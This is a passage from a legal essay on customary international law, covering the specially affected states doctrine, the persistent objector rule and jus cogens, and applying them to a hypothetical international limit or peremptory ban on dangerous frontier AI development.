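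Dissenting judges Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen criticised the Court for not treating every state as specially affected by nuclear weapons. Judge Shi of China voted with the majority but warned against giving too much weight to the practice of a few powerful states, because the international community rests on the equality of states. These objections are serious, but accepting them would not by itself have established a customary ban, since a substantial group of states was still openly preparing to use the weapons.

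### The Baxter paradox

The more states join a treaty, the harder it can be to prove that its rules are also custom, as the American lawyer Richard Baxter, who later became an ICJ judge, pointed out in lectures at The Hague in 1970. If 190 states join a treaty and keep it, their conduct shows only that they keep their treaties. Evidence that states feel bound apart from the treaty has to come from the few that stayed out, and they may have stayed out because they wanted to do what it forbids. This is known as the Baxter paradox. The same problem weakened the Danish and Dutch evidence in 1969.

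The Commission recognises Baxter's difficulty without naming him. It says that how parties act towards non-parties, and how non-parties act towards parties or among themselves, has "particular value" as evidence. If a party refused a non-party something the treaty forbids, and said that general law required the refusal, that would be much stronger evidence than ordinary compliance between parties.

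Two other considerations make the paradox less serious. In 1969 the Court suggested that very wide membership in a treaty might be enough by itself to create a customary rule if it includes the specially affected states. Courts can also treat what states say as evidence of custom. In the *Nicaragua* case in 1986, the ICJ found a customary ban on the use of force, although the UN Charter already banned it for nearly every state. The Court relied partly on states' support for General Assembly resolutions. A holdout can fairly answer that it never supported those resolutions. Neither consideration helps much if the non-parties are the states whose conduct the treaty was meant to change.

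### Who is specially affected by frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train them on very large numbers of specialised chips, and few countries have the companies and data centres to do it. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the United States held about three quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, and China about 15 per cent, though the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. These shares will have changed since, but in 2026 the leading developers are still mostly American, with Chinese companies next.

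Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. Taiwan complicates any claim about state practice because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

On one reading, the specially affected states are those that host the developers and the chips. A limit on training would directly restrict their industries and armed forces, and they know the most about what compliance would involve. The Commission's phrase "particularly involved in the relevant activity" fits them well. This reading is also close to the American position on nuclear weapons.

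On the other reading, the specially affected states are those most exposed to harm, such as a country whose banks or hospitals run on foreign models it cannot inspect, or one too poor to defend its networks against automated attacks. The Commission's words "most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule" could cover them. But if the danger is a loss of control over AI that threatens everyone, then, as in the nuclear case, either all states are specially affected or none are.

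Neither group can rely on the behaviour of companies. Under Conclusion 4, the conduct of actors other than states does not help to create custom, though it may be relevant in assessing what states do. A developer's voluntary pause in a training run would not be state practice, but a law requiring the pause would be. Sulaiman observes that states in the Global South often copy AI laws written in the Global North, and urges them to legislate for their own circumstances so that their practice is on record when custom forms.

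### A limit that 150 states accept

Suppose that 150 of the UN's 193 members ratify a treaty forbidding anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power without international approval. The United States, China and the few other states whose companies train the largest models stay out. They declare that they remain free to exceed the limit, and their companies continue to do so. After five years, a party to the treaty claims that the limit has become customary law and binds the states that stayed out.

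The rule could probably pass the first test. It is general, and its precise threshold need not be an obstacle, since the twelve-mile limit of the territorial sea is now custom. The argument would be much weaker if a committee changed the threshold every year or if parties could make reservations to the rule. At most, a broad duty to control very large training runs might become custom.

Ratification is also impressively wide, at about 78 per cent of UN members, compared with fewer than a third of coastal states in the North Sea cases. But the Commission says that the participating states should include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule, and most of the 150 have no company that could train such a model. Their abstention resembles that of the many states that do not build nuclear weapons because they cannot. Useful evidence would come from states with a real choice, such as a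 party with cheap electricity that turned away a foreign data centre, citing general international law.

If the developer states are the specially affected ones, the claim fails, because their practice contradicts the rule. It makes little difference whether their opposition counts as a veto or only as very weighty evidence, since they carry out nearly all the training that the rule would forbid.

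If the exposed states are the specially affected ones, the claim is stronger. The 150 include most of the countries that the supporters have in mind, and their laws, protests and votes all count as practice. The developer states can no longer say that custom is impossible without them. The claim would still probably fail after five years, because the practice must also be consistent, and governments that deny the rule exists permit almost every training run above the threshold. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ was willing to treat inconsistent conduct as a breach where the state defended itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule, but the developer states are not claiming an exception.

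The best reading of the Commission's commentary is that the practice of both developer and exposed states counts, as in its investment example, and the claim fails on that reading too. But letting both groups block a customary rule favors the developer states, because under the *Lotus* principle they need no rule permitting them to train models. The exposed states need a new rule, so being able to block one is of little use to them.

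The result could change if the developer states split. If China joined and adopted a law enforcing the limit while the United States stayed out, the United States could still block the rule under the strictest American version of the doctrine, which lets one specially affected state do so. Under the Commission's approach, the rule would depend on whether practice was now general enough, which would be less certain with China's companies held to the limit. If both states joined, the treaty would have the representative membership that was missing in the North Sea cases, and the remaining non-parties would find it hard to show that their practice mattered more than everyone else's. Custom could then bind a small state that stayed outside the treaty to attract developers, unless it had objected while the rule was forming.

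## Can a state escape a customary rule by objecting from the start?

A state that stays silent while a customary rule forms is usually bound by it, but a state that objects early and consistently may not be. The International Law Commission (2018) set out this persistent objector rule in Conclusion 15. If a state objects while a customary rule is still forming, the rule is "not opposable" to that state for as long as it maintains its objection. This means other states cannot hold the objector to the rule, though they must still follow it among themselves.

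If a significant number of states object, the general practice that custom requires is missing and no rule forms for anyone. Resistance from the nuclear-armed states and their allies had that effect in the ICJ's 1996 opinion. A persistent objector, by contrast, has to prove that it is exempt from a rule that formed despite its protests. Governments often try both to block a rule and to secure an exemption from it. States that wanted a territorial sea of three, four or six miles hoped to make their own limit the general rule, and they also refused to let anyone enforce a wider one against them. They eventually accepted twelve miles as part of the overall bargain on the law of the sea.

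### What the objector has to do

The state must object before the rule exists. The Commission rejects any "subsequent objector" rule, so a state that protests after the rule has formed is in breach. But nobody announces the date on which a custom forms, and the Commission admits that the line between objecting and violating can be hard to draw. It advises states to object as early as possible.

The objection must also be clear, but it need not take any particular form. A state can object in words alone, without ever doing what it claims to be free to do. Conduct can strengthen a stated objection, but quietly ignoring an emerging rule is probably not enough. Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, finds that other states have not accepted contrary conduct as an objection unless the objecting state also explained its position.

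The objecting state must make sure other states know about its objection. A minister's speech at home or an internal legal memorandum is not enough.

The persistence requirement caused the most argument. The International Law Commission requires a state to repeat its objection, both before and after the rule forms, whenever silence might reasonably suggest that it had given up the objection. A state need not respond on every occasion, especially if its position is well known, but its statements must contain no significant contradictions. In comments submitted before the Commission finished its work, the Netherlands stated a "persistent objection" to this requirement. It argued that a state that has made its refusal clear while the rule is forming has done all that a system based on consent can require, and should lose its exemption only if its later conduct or statements support the rule.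 Israel also thought one clear objection at the right time was enough, and wanted any retraction to be explicit.

The Commission kept the requirement but dropped an example from its 2016 draft, in which a state might have to speak up at a conference that reaffirmed the rule. The United States had complained that governments stay quiet at conferences for many reasons unrelated to law.

Green treats consistency as a separate condition, because a state can object often and still occasionally endorse the rule. He thinks the Commission's phrase about significant contradictions may be too lenient, since a single explicit statement in favour of a rule appears to defeat the objection. He gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as an example.

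Conclusion 15 leaves open whether any objection can work against a peremptory norm. New Zealand asked the Commission to say outright that it cannot.

### The two founding cases

Lawyers usually trace the persistent objector rule to two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In both, the Court decided the point before it mentioned the state's objection.

After a failed military rebellion in October 1948, Peru charged the opposition leader Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre with rebellion. He took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima on 3 January 1949. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave safely. Peru replied that he was an ordinary criminal. Colombia then claimed that the state granting asylum could decide alone whether the offence was political, and that its decision bound Peru.

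The International Court of Justice (1950) found no such power in the treaties between the two states, so Colombia had to rely on a regional custom among Latin American countries. The Court held that a state relying on such a custom must prove that it binds the other state. Colombia's examples showed too much "fluctuation and discrepancy", and too much political expediency, to prove the custom. The Court added that, even if the custom existed among some Latin American states, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying the Montevideo Conventions of 1933 and 1939, the first to include such a rule.

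That addition was unnecessary, since the Court had just found that there was no custom. It also concerned a regional custom. General custom binds states that never took a position on it, but the Nordic governments told the Commission that a regional custom requires acceptance by each state concerned. On that view, Peru did not need to object. Peru's conduct also would not clearly pass the Commission's test today, since not ratifying a treaty falls well short of an unambiguous protest.

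The *Fisheries* case arose from a Norwegian decree of 1935, which reserved fishing grounds off the country's northern coast. Some 120,000 islands, islets and rocks line much of that coast. Norway drew straight lines between the outermost points and measured its four-mile zone from those lines rather than from the shore. Britain, whose trawlers Norway had been arresting, argued that no line across a bay could be longer than ten miles unless Norway had a historic title, and that the same limit applied between islands.

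The International Court of Justice (1951) rejected the ten-mile rule because some states had adopted it and others had chosen different limits. It added that the rule "would appear to be inapplicable as against Norway" in any event, since Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast. The official summary, the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries (United Kingdom v. Norway)* (1951), omits "would appear to be" and states that the rule "is inapplicable".

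Counsel for Norway said that the country relied on history to justify how it applied the general law, not to claim exceptional rights. The Court agreed that straight lines were an application of general law to an unusual coast, and it also relied on the fact that other states, including Britain, had long tolerated Norway's system. The international lawyer Ian Brownlie, who helped popularise the term "persistent objector", even read the case as one in which Norway objected late and other states then acquiesced.

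The two passages are therefore *obiter*, remarks that were not needed to decide the case. They show that the judges found the idea natural enough to mention in passing twice in thirteen months, but not what happens when a rule has actually formed and a single state rejects it.

### Has anyone actually escaped a rule this way?

The American scholars Jonathan Charney and Ted Stein pressed that question in 1985. Charney saw little role for the rule in theory or practice. Stein accepted that it might have a place in theory but found almost no sign that states had used it. In *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, Elias re-examined their examples to defend the rule.

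Japan, for example, opposed the twelve-mile fishing zones that other Pacific states claimed from the 1960s. It made agreements that deliberately left unclear whether the zones were legal, and it later accepted the zones. Charney treated this as an objector giving way. Elias replied that Japan was not bound until it agreed, because the coastal states had to bargain with it. He also doubted that the rule had yet settled, in which case Japan was helping to make it.

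The United States likewise refused to recognise coastal states' control over migrating tuna, and put trade embargoes on countries that seized its boats. In 1987 it signed a treaty with Pacific island states that let American boats fish across ten million square miles. Elias took this as evidence that dissent had worked. But Congress dropped the American position on tuna in 1990, which fits Charney's account better.

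The dispute over nationalised property is less useful to either side of this debate. Western governments insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, while many newly independent states wanted a more flexible standard. Charney thought Western objections had failed to stop the weaker standard. Elias answered that no general rule had replaced the old one, so there was no new rule for objectors to be exempt from.

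He conceded that apartheid was the sceptics' strongest example. South Africa defended its system for decades, and no one treated it as exempt from the ban on institutionalised racial discrimination. Its lawyers told the ICJ that it had never violated racial equality and was only promoting separate development. That was an argument about what the rule meant, but Elias thought this made little difference, because a state's reading of a rule is part of whether it accepts the rule. Most defenders of the exemption for objecting states now explain the case by the ban's peremptory status, so the exemption would still apply to ordinary custom.

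Patrick Dumberry, another sceptic, argued in 2010 that the concept is incoherent and that states have not managed to keep an exemption once a rule was firmly established. Green's book-length study of the practice concludes that the rule does exist. He counts claims such as Britain's objection to a total ban on reprisals against civilians, and the American government's 2005 statement to a federal court about the use of herbicides in Vietnam. Switzerland told the Commission that it accepted the rule but had never used it. Green concludes that states invoke the rule more often in this century than before, though still not often. He objected when the Commission's 2016 draft said that states invoked it "quite frequently". The wording in the final commentary, "not infrequently", is only slightly weaker.

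A minority of the Commission's members doubted the rule, and South Korea called it one of the most controversial issues in the theory of custom. But few governments contest it, and a rule about how custom works presumably depends on what governments accept.

There is good evidence that states claim the exemption and that others recognise the claim as a legitimate kind of argument. There is little evidence of a state keeping its exemption for decades against determined pressure, which would matter most to a holdout. Green's partial answer is that having to keep objecting gives a state time but then tends to bring it back into line, so abandoned objections are to be expected. This defends the rule's existence, but it also suggests that the protection often doesn't last.

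Charney's theoretical objection is harder to dismiss. If custom rests on consent, a single refusal should be enough to exempt a state, and if it rests on something else, repeated refusals should make no difference. Elias answers that consent can still play a part without being the sole basis of custom, and that in practice whether a rule emerges depends on the balance of support and dissent. Green defends the persistence requirement on practical grounds, because it tests whether the objector is serious and lets other states know where they stand. The persistent objector rule is easier to defend as a compromise between stable general law and respect for determined dissent than as a deduction from consent.

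### Leaving a custom later

In 2010, the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati proposed letting states withdraw, after giving notice, from at least some customary rules that already bind them. They pointed out that many treaties let a party withdraw this way, yet the prevailing view is that a state can never withdraw alone from a customary rule. They argued that this view is more recent than lawyers assume, since some earlier writers allowed states to leave certain customary rules if they gave notice.

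Bradley and Gulati's proposal would appeal to states that became independent after most custom had formed. It would also let a government accept a rule while it was easy to follow and leave once it became burdensome. Requiring notice would limit surprise, but it would not help neighbours that had already given something up in reliance on the rule. Green places Bradley and Gulati in a small minority and defends the deadline for objecting because it keeps the law stable and limits exceptions.

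### The nuclear ban treaty

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state took part. The same day, the American, British and French missions to the UN said in a joint statement that their countries would never join the treaty, that their legal obligations would not change, and that they would not accept any claim that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed in any way to its development.

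This is a very deliberate use of the persistent objector's method, though the statement does not name the rule. The objection was public, plainly worded and made on the first possible day. NATO repeated the position in September 2017, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT did so together in October 2018.

The three governments were trying mainly to stop a custom from forming, and as long as so many nuclear-armed states and their allies reject a ban, they may never need an exemption. If a custom formed anyway, their statement would help them claim one. But the statement addresses only the effects of one treaty. If a customary ban on using nuclear weapons grew out of the general law protecting civilians in war, opponents could argue that the three had never objected to that law, which they do accept. A government that wanted to stay free of a future custom on training AI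 models would do better to object to the rule itself, whatever its origin. This would take a few paragraphs each time the subject came up.

### American mining of the deep seabed

The longest-running test of the rule concerns nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that lie on the Pacific seabed, beyond any state's continental shelf. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state may own the area, an international body manages it, and all states share in the benefits.

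In December 1969 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for a halt to seabed mining until states had agreed on a regime. A year later it voted for the Declaration of Principles, which the Assembly adopted by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration made the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, ruled out national claims, and provided that all mining should come under an international regime that states had yet to create.

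While the negotiations continued, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which authorised the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine. The Act records the 1970 vote but states that the United States had expected a treaty to define the principle. It describes seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, subject to reasonable regard for other users, and it disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed.

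In 1982 the United States voted against the Law of the Sea Convention, which created the International Seabed Authority to control deep seabed mining. President Reagan repeated in March 1983 that this mining remained open to all nations. The United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy and Japan had passed national laws permitting it, and several of these "reciprocating states" agreed to respect one another's sites. Around 1990, Elias cited Brownlie's suggestion that the dissenting states might count as persistent objectors. He also cited the textbook writers Churchill and Lowe, who thought the ICJ would probably find that the national laws were inconsistent with the UN declarations but that the declarations did not legally bind the dissenters.

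The group then broke up, as a 1994 agreement rewrote the mining provisions to meet Western complaints and America's partners joined the Convention. The United States signed that agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but the Senate never approved the agreement or the Convention.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 Act. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm already held exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied that no state may exploit the area outside the Convention's framework, whether or not it is a party. China said the order violated international law. In July 2025 the Authority's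 Council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 NOAA completed a rule allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and The Metals Company refiled for a larger area.

Whether the United States is a persistent objector depends on the rule. It cannot claim exemption from the rule against owning the seabed, because it voted for that rule in 1970 and wrote it into a US statute. The contested rule is the narrower one that nobody may mine without the Authority's permission.

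The United States has a good case that it objected in time. Its 1970 vote counts against it, but a duty to get permission from a body that did not yet exist could hardly have been custom then. By the time the Convention defined the Authority, the United States had objected clearly and publicly by statute, by its vote and through its president.

The United States' claim is weakest on consistency. The 1994 agreement reaffirms the common heritage principle, and the United States signed it and sat in the Authority for four years. If one contrary statement ends the exemption, as Green suggests, this might have done so. Three things count against that conclusion. The ICJ refused in 1969 to treat West Germany's signature of an unratified treaty as acceptance of its rules. The 1980 Act stayed in force throughout, and NOAA kept extending old exploration licences under it. A state can also agree to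 join an institution on revised terms without conceding that the institution governs outsiders. The United States probably qualifies as a persistent objector to the narrower rule, though a court could reasonably find that its conduct in the 1990s had ended the objection.

The United States may not need the exemption, because the Authority would first have to prove that the permission requirement is customary law. Most of the supporting practice comes from states that are only following a treaty they joined.

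Even a successful claim would exempt the United States from the customary rule without obliging other states to recognise the miners' American permit. Under Article 137 of the Convention, its roughly 170 parties must not recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes from the area outside the Convention's rules. Japan, where The Metals Company has tested its nodules at a smelter, is a party.

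## Are there rules no state can refuse, and could a ban on dangerous AI become one?

A few rules of international law bind every state, even one that objected from the start. Lawyers call them peremptory norms, or *jus cogens* (Latin for "compelling law"), and the ban on genocide is the standard example. Two states may agree to give up their diplomats' immunity in each other's courts, since that concerns only them, but they cannot agree to commit genocide. If a ban on dangerous AI ever became a peremptory norm, even a persistent objector would lose its exemption.

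### The definition in the Vienna Convention

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises as permitting no derogation, meaning that states cannot agree on something different in its place. Only a later norm of the same kind can change it. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states make it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty also becomes void and ends if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm.

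Neither article gives examples or specifies how many states make up the community "as a whole". At the Vienna conference Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that a very large majority would be enough, so one state with a few supporters could not block a norm. France, which thought the concept too uncertain, cast the only vote against the Convention in 1969 and has never joined it.

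Older writers derived peremptory norms from natural law and thought them unchangeable, as Dire Tladi explains in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*. Tladi, who led the International Law Commission's work on the subject and now sits on the ICJ, thinks states accepted the concept largely in response to the atrocities of the Second World War, despite a lack of earlier authority for it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes peremptory status depend on acceptance by states collectively, so a large majority can bind a minority that refuses.

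### The Commission's test

The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) sets out how to identify these norms. Under Conclusion 4, anyone who claims that a norm is peremptory must show that it belongs to general international law, which excludes rules between two states or within one region. They must also show that the international community of states as a whole accepts that nobody may derogate from the norm and that only another peremptory norm can modify it.

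The Commission treats whether a rule is law and whether it allows exceptions as separate questions, so even strong evidence of the first does not settle the second. For example, states agree almost universally that diplomats have immunity, but they have never held that two governments may not waive it between themselves.

Conclusion 7 requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States", though not by all of them. A 2019 draft required only a very large majority. The Commission gave no figure. Companies, campaign groups and scientists can provide context, but their views do not count towards the majority.

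Evidence that states accept a norm as peremptory can include governments' public statements, legal opinions and diplomatic letters, as well as constitutions, statutes, national court decisions, treaty provisions and resolutions. Decisions of international courts, especially the ICJ, are a subsidiary means of identifying such a norm. They help show what states have accepted but cannot replace that acceptance.

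The Commission also says that peremptory norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", but it presents this as a description of such norms, not as one of the two criteria. Showing that a rule protects a fundamental value therefore explains why states might make it peremptory, but doesn't prove that they have.

An annex lists eight examples. Six are bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the right of self-determination. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not show how the test works in practice, because the Commission collected norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work. Tladi thinks the high threshold keeps out some norms that most deserve the status, such as the ban on sex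 discrimination and certain rules protecting the environment.

### What peremptory status changes

In 2018 the Commission left open whether a persistent objector could be exempt from a peremptory norm. Conclusion 14 of its 2022 text states that the persistent objector rule does not apply to such norms. A norm that has the majority it needs therefore binds objectors too, though enough objections beforehand could prevent it from getting that majority.

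A state can normally justify breaking a rule by showing, for instance, that it acted out of necessity, that it was taking lawful countermeasures against an earlier breach, or that the other state consented. Under Conclusion 18, no such justification is available for breaching a peremptory norm. Peremptory norms also override conflicting rules of custom and conflicting binding decisions of international organisations.

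If a state breaches a peremptory norm grossly or systematically, other states must cooperate through lawful means to end the breach. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

Peremptory rules are not enforced automatically. The Commission recommends that a state which considers a treaty void for conflicting with one notify the other states concerned in writing and normally wait at least three months for objections. If a state objects and offers to take the dispute to the ICJ, the first state should not act on its claim until the dispute is resolved. Peremptory status also does not give a court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda, the ICJ accepted in 2006 that the ban on genocide was peremptory, but it could not hear the case because Rwanda had not consented.

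### Two states that objected

Apartheid South Africa had one of the best claims of any state in history to be a persistent objector. At the first session of the UN General Assembly in 1946, India complained about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin, and South Africa answered that this was a domestic matter. It gave much the same answer for decades, while other states made treaties against racial discrimination in 1965 and apartheid in 1973.

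South Africa's objections did not help it. In October 1976 it declared the Transkei independent, the first of four "homelands" through which it meant to strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. The General Assembly rejected the declaration as invalid with no votes against, and no other UN member recognised any of the four. States now have a duty under Conclusion 19 to refuse recognition in such cases.

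The usual explanation for why South Africa's objections to the ban on apartheid failed is that the ban was peremptory, but this explanation is partly retrospective. In the 1960s and 1970s governments mostly argued that apartheid violated the UN Charter, which South Africa had accepted in 1945. If they were right, South Africa was breaking its own promise, and its objections would have failed even without a peremptory norm.

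The case of Michael Domingues is a clearer test, because the United States had expressly refused the rule against executing people for crimes they committed before the age of eighteen. When it ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it reserved the right to carry out such executions. Domingues was sixteen when he killed a woman and her four-year-old son in Nevada in 1993, and a court sentenced him to death.

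Domingues complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States that examines complaints and makes recommendations. The American government replied that custom set no minimum age of eighteen and that, if it did, the United States had persistently objected. The commission had found no agreement on the age in 1987, but in October 2002 it reported that this had changed. Almost every state had joined the 1989 children's rights convention, which bans executions for crimes committed before the age of eighteen, though the United States and Somalia had not. Only a handful of countries still carried out such executions. The commission held that the ban had become peremptory and bound the United States despite its objections.

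The evidence for a general ban on executing juveniles was strong. There was less evidence that states accepted the ban as allowing no exceptions, because most of the same ratifications and laws would exist if it were an ordinary customary rule. The International Law Commission cites the report for linking peremptory norms to fundamental values, but does not include the ban in its own list of these norms.

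The report did not stop the executions. In April 2003 Oklahoma executed Scott Hain for a crime he had committed at seventeen. The US Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, in *Roper v. Simmons*, relying on the US Constitution and citing foreign opinion only as confirmation of its own view.

### A court declares a new norm about irreversible damage

The nearest precedent for a peremptory norm against a danger to everyone comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. It adopted Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 in response on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. The court found that *jus cogens* prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly upset the balance of the ecosystem on which species depend. The vote on this point was four to three, according to IGSD's *Highlights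 Interamerican Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion on Climate Emergency* (2025).

The Court's reasoning, in paragraphs 287 to 294, begins with the risk of irreversible damage to the ecosystems that sustain life. In paragraph 288 it finds that advances in science have led states to a consensus about existential risks and the conduct that creates them. Its examples include the irreversible clearing of vital primary forests, massive loss of species, lasting large-scale pollution of water or air, and permanent disruption of natural cycles such as the carbon cycle.

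The official summary of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) connects this conduct, in paragraph 291, with rights that the law already protects. Nobody can enjoy life or health on an uninhabitable planet, and some of the bans protecting those rights are already peremptory. The summary argues that failing to prohibit such conduct categorically would undermine the conditions for enforcing those bans. The Court therefore treats the obligation to preserve the ecosystem as peremptory too. It bases this step on the principle of effectiveness, which requires interpreting rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. The Court adds that the new norm is necessary, expresses universal values and contradicts no existing law.

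The argument is weakest where it moves from "necessary" to "peremptory". People also need food and a working police force to enjoy the rights that peremptory norms protect, but a state does not breach *jus cogens* merely by running its police badly. A rule can be necessary to uphold a peremptory norm and still allow exceptions. Under Article 53, whether it allows them depends on what states have accepted.

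Hernandez López (2025), the Court's President at the time, made that objection in her dissent, *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*. She found no clear and uniform consensus among states that the obligation allows no exceptions, since even the Paris Agreement leaves them wide discretion. Environmental law also differs from the ban on torture because it requires reasonable care and permits some damage after an impact assessment. She noted that even the older rule against harming a neighbour's environment has not become peremptory. She was willing to call the obligation one owed to all states, which is a separate category. Judges Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg also voted against the finding.

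Some participants in the hearings had claimed that the Court had already settled the point, but Hernandez López disagreed. In its 2023 judgment on pollution from a metal smelter in La Oroya, Peru, the Court had called for the "progressive recognition" of such a prohibition as peremptory. She read this as describing a process still under way. Eighteen months after that judgment, the majority treated the process as complete.

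Even supporters accept that the Court did not follow the International Law Commission's method. Markus Gehring, in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, acknowledges this and defends the result. He argues that the requirement of acceptance should be more flexible when human life itself is at stake, and that near-universal climate treaties make it hard to distinguish separate custom from treaty compliance. He also lists states that had told the ICJ that climate or environmental norms were or might be peremptory, among them Vanuatu, Panama, Ghana and Burkina Faso. But he names fewer than a dozen, none of them a major emitter, which is far from a very large and representative majority. He also acknowledges that several other states expressly denied that climate norms were peremptory.

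The finding has had a mixed reception. Nucera (2025), in *Reflections on the identification of the prohibition to cause irreversible damage*, treats it as a regional approach to identifying peremptory norms and asks in his title whether the result is "promotional" *jus cogens*. DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* examines gaps in the reasoning, several of which the dissenting judges had noted. In June 2026 Hernandez López returned to the subject in Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026), calling the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" and describing it as an invitation to debate. Verfassungsblog's *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026), published a few days later, welcomed the opinion's main findings as structural shifts in the law.

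The ICJ's view would carry more weight worldwide, but it did not call climate duties peremptory in the opinion it issued three weeks after the Inter-American Court published its own. A request to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). For now, the Inter-American Court's finding shows that an international court can be persuaded by an argument from catastrophe, but it is poor evidence that states have been persuaded.

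### What would a ban on dangerous AI prohibit?

A peremptory ban on AI would have to define clearly what it prohibits, and "dangerous AI" is too vague. If the ban covered training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, states would have to revise the figure as chips and training methods improved, but only another peremptory norm can modify a peremptory norm. Governments would also want to license safe projects above the limit, which would create exceptions to the ban.

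The ban could instead cover any system more capable than humans at nearly everything, until there was good evidence that people could control it. That condition alone would not prevent the ban from becoming a rule no state can refuse, since the law on killing is also qualified by the word "arbitrary". But states would have to agree on what evidence was good enough, and researchers currently disagree about that.

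A narrower ban has the best chance of becoming such a rule. It would forbid a state to build or run an AI system, or knowingly let anyone else do so, if the state has strong reason to believe that nobody could control the system and that it might kill a large part of humanity. It is hard to imagine a government defending a right to do that.

A ban on dangerous AI would be hard to apply. An official who tortures a prisoner knows what he is doing, but whether an AI system might escape control has to be predicted, and an accused government would say that its system was safe. South Africa used a similar defence when it claimed that separate development was not discrimination. Other states could see apartheid for themselves, but outsiders often cannot inspect an unreleased AI system.

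Companies do most AI development, so the rule would also have to require states to control them. That would be a duty of care, which Hernandez López thought unlike a peremptory norm. Genocide law, however, combines a duty of care with an absolute ban. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It described this as a duty to use all means reasonably available, without having to guarantee success. But the part of genocide law that everyone accepts as peremptory is the ban on committing genocide, and a norm on AI would rely far more on the duty to prevent.

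A peremptory ban would take away states' legal excuses for breaking it, which is both its main attraction and a reason for states to resist it. A government could not justify building an uncontrollable system by pointing out that a rival was already building one, so the usual argument for racing would have no legal force. Governments that fear losing such a race would be reluctant to give up that argument in advance, and this kind of reluctance prevents acceptance by the international community of states "as a whole".

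### Does such a ban pass the Commission's test?

To meet the first criterion, a ban would have to be a norm of general international law. No treaty with worldwide membership forbids any kind of AI development. A customary limit would face the same problem as the 150-state example in the discussion of custom, because the states whose companies do nearly all the relevant work would still permit it. The customary duty to prevent harm to other countries applies generally and could cover some dangerous uses of AI, but it requires states to take care and does not prohibit a technology.

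Peremptory status cannot make up for a failure at this stage by overriding the developer states' objections. The persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms, but an objector loses its exemption only after the norm exists. As long as the objections are weighty enough to prevent a general rule from forming, no rule exists that could become peremptory.

The second criterion is acceptance that the norm allows no exception, and there is almost none of the evidence the Commission lists for this. No government appears to have declared that a ban on developing any form of AI is already peremptory. A UN General Assembly resolution adopted without a vote in March 2024 called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it was not binding. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, but it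 excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it is weak evidence that its makers think no exception is possible. Open letters from scientists and promises by AI companies do not count towards the required majority of states.

Biological weapons suggest how demanding this criterion is. Nearly every state has joined the 1972 convention that bans developing and possessing them, and no government openly claims a right to have them. Half a century later, the Commission's list contains no separate ban on possessing them, although the basic rules of humanitarian law would cover most uses.

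### Deriving the ban from norms that states already accept

The best case for a peremptory ban is that it is already part of norms that nearly all states, including the United States and China, accept as peremptory. This case doesn't depend on counting the governments that support the new ban. The Inter-American Court's reasoning is a model for it. The law absolutely forbids genocide and crimes against humanity, and human extinction would destroy everyone those bans protect. On this argument, it would be incoherent to forbid the destruction of one people while leaving states free to run a serious risk of destroying all of them.

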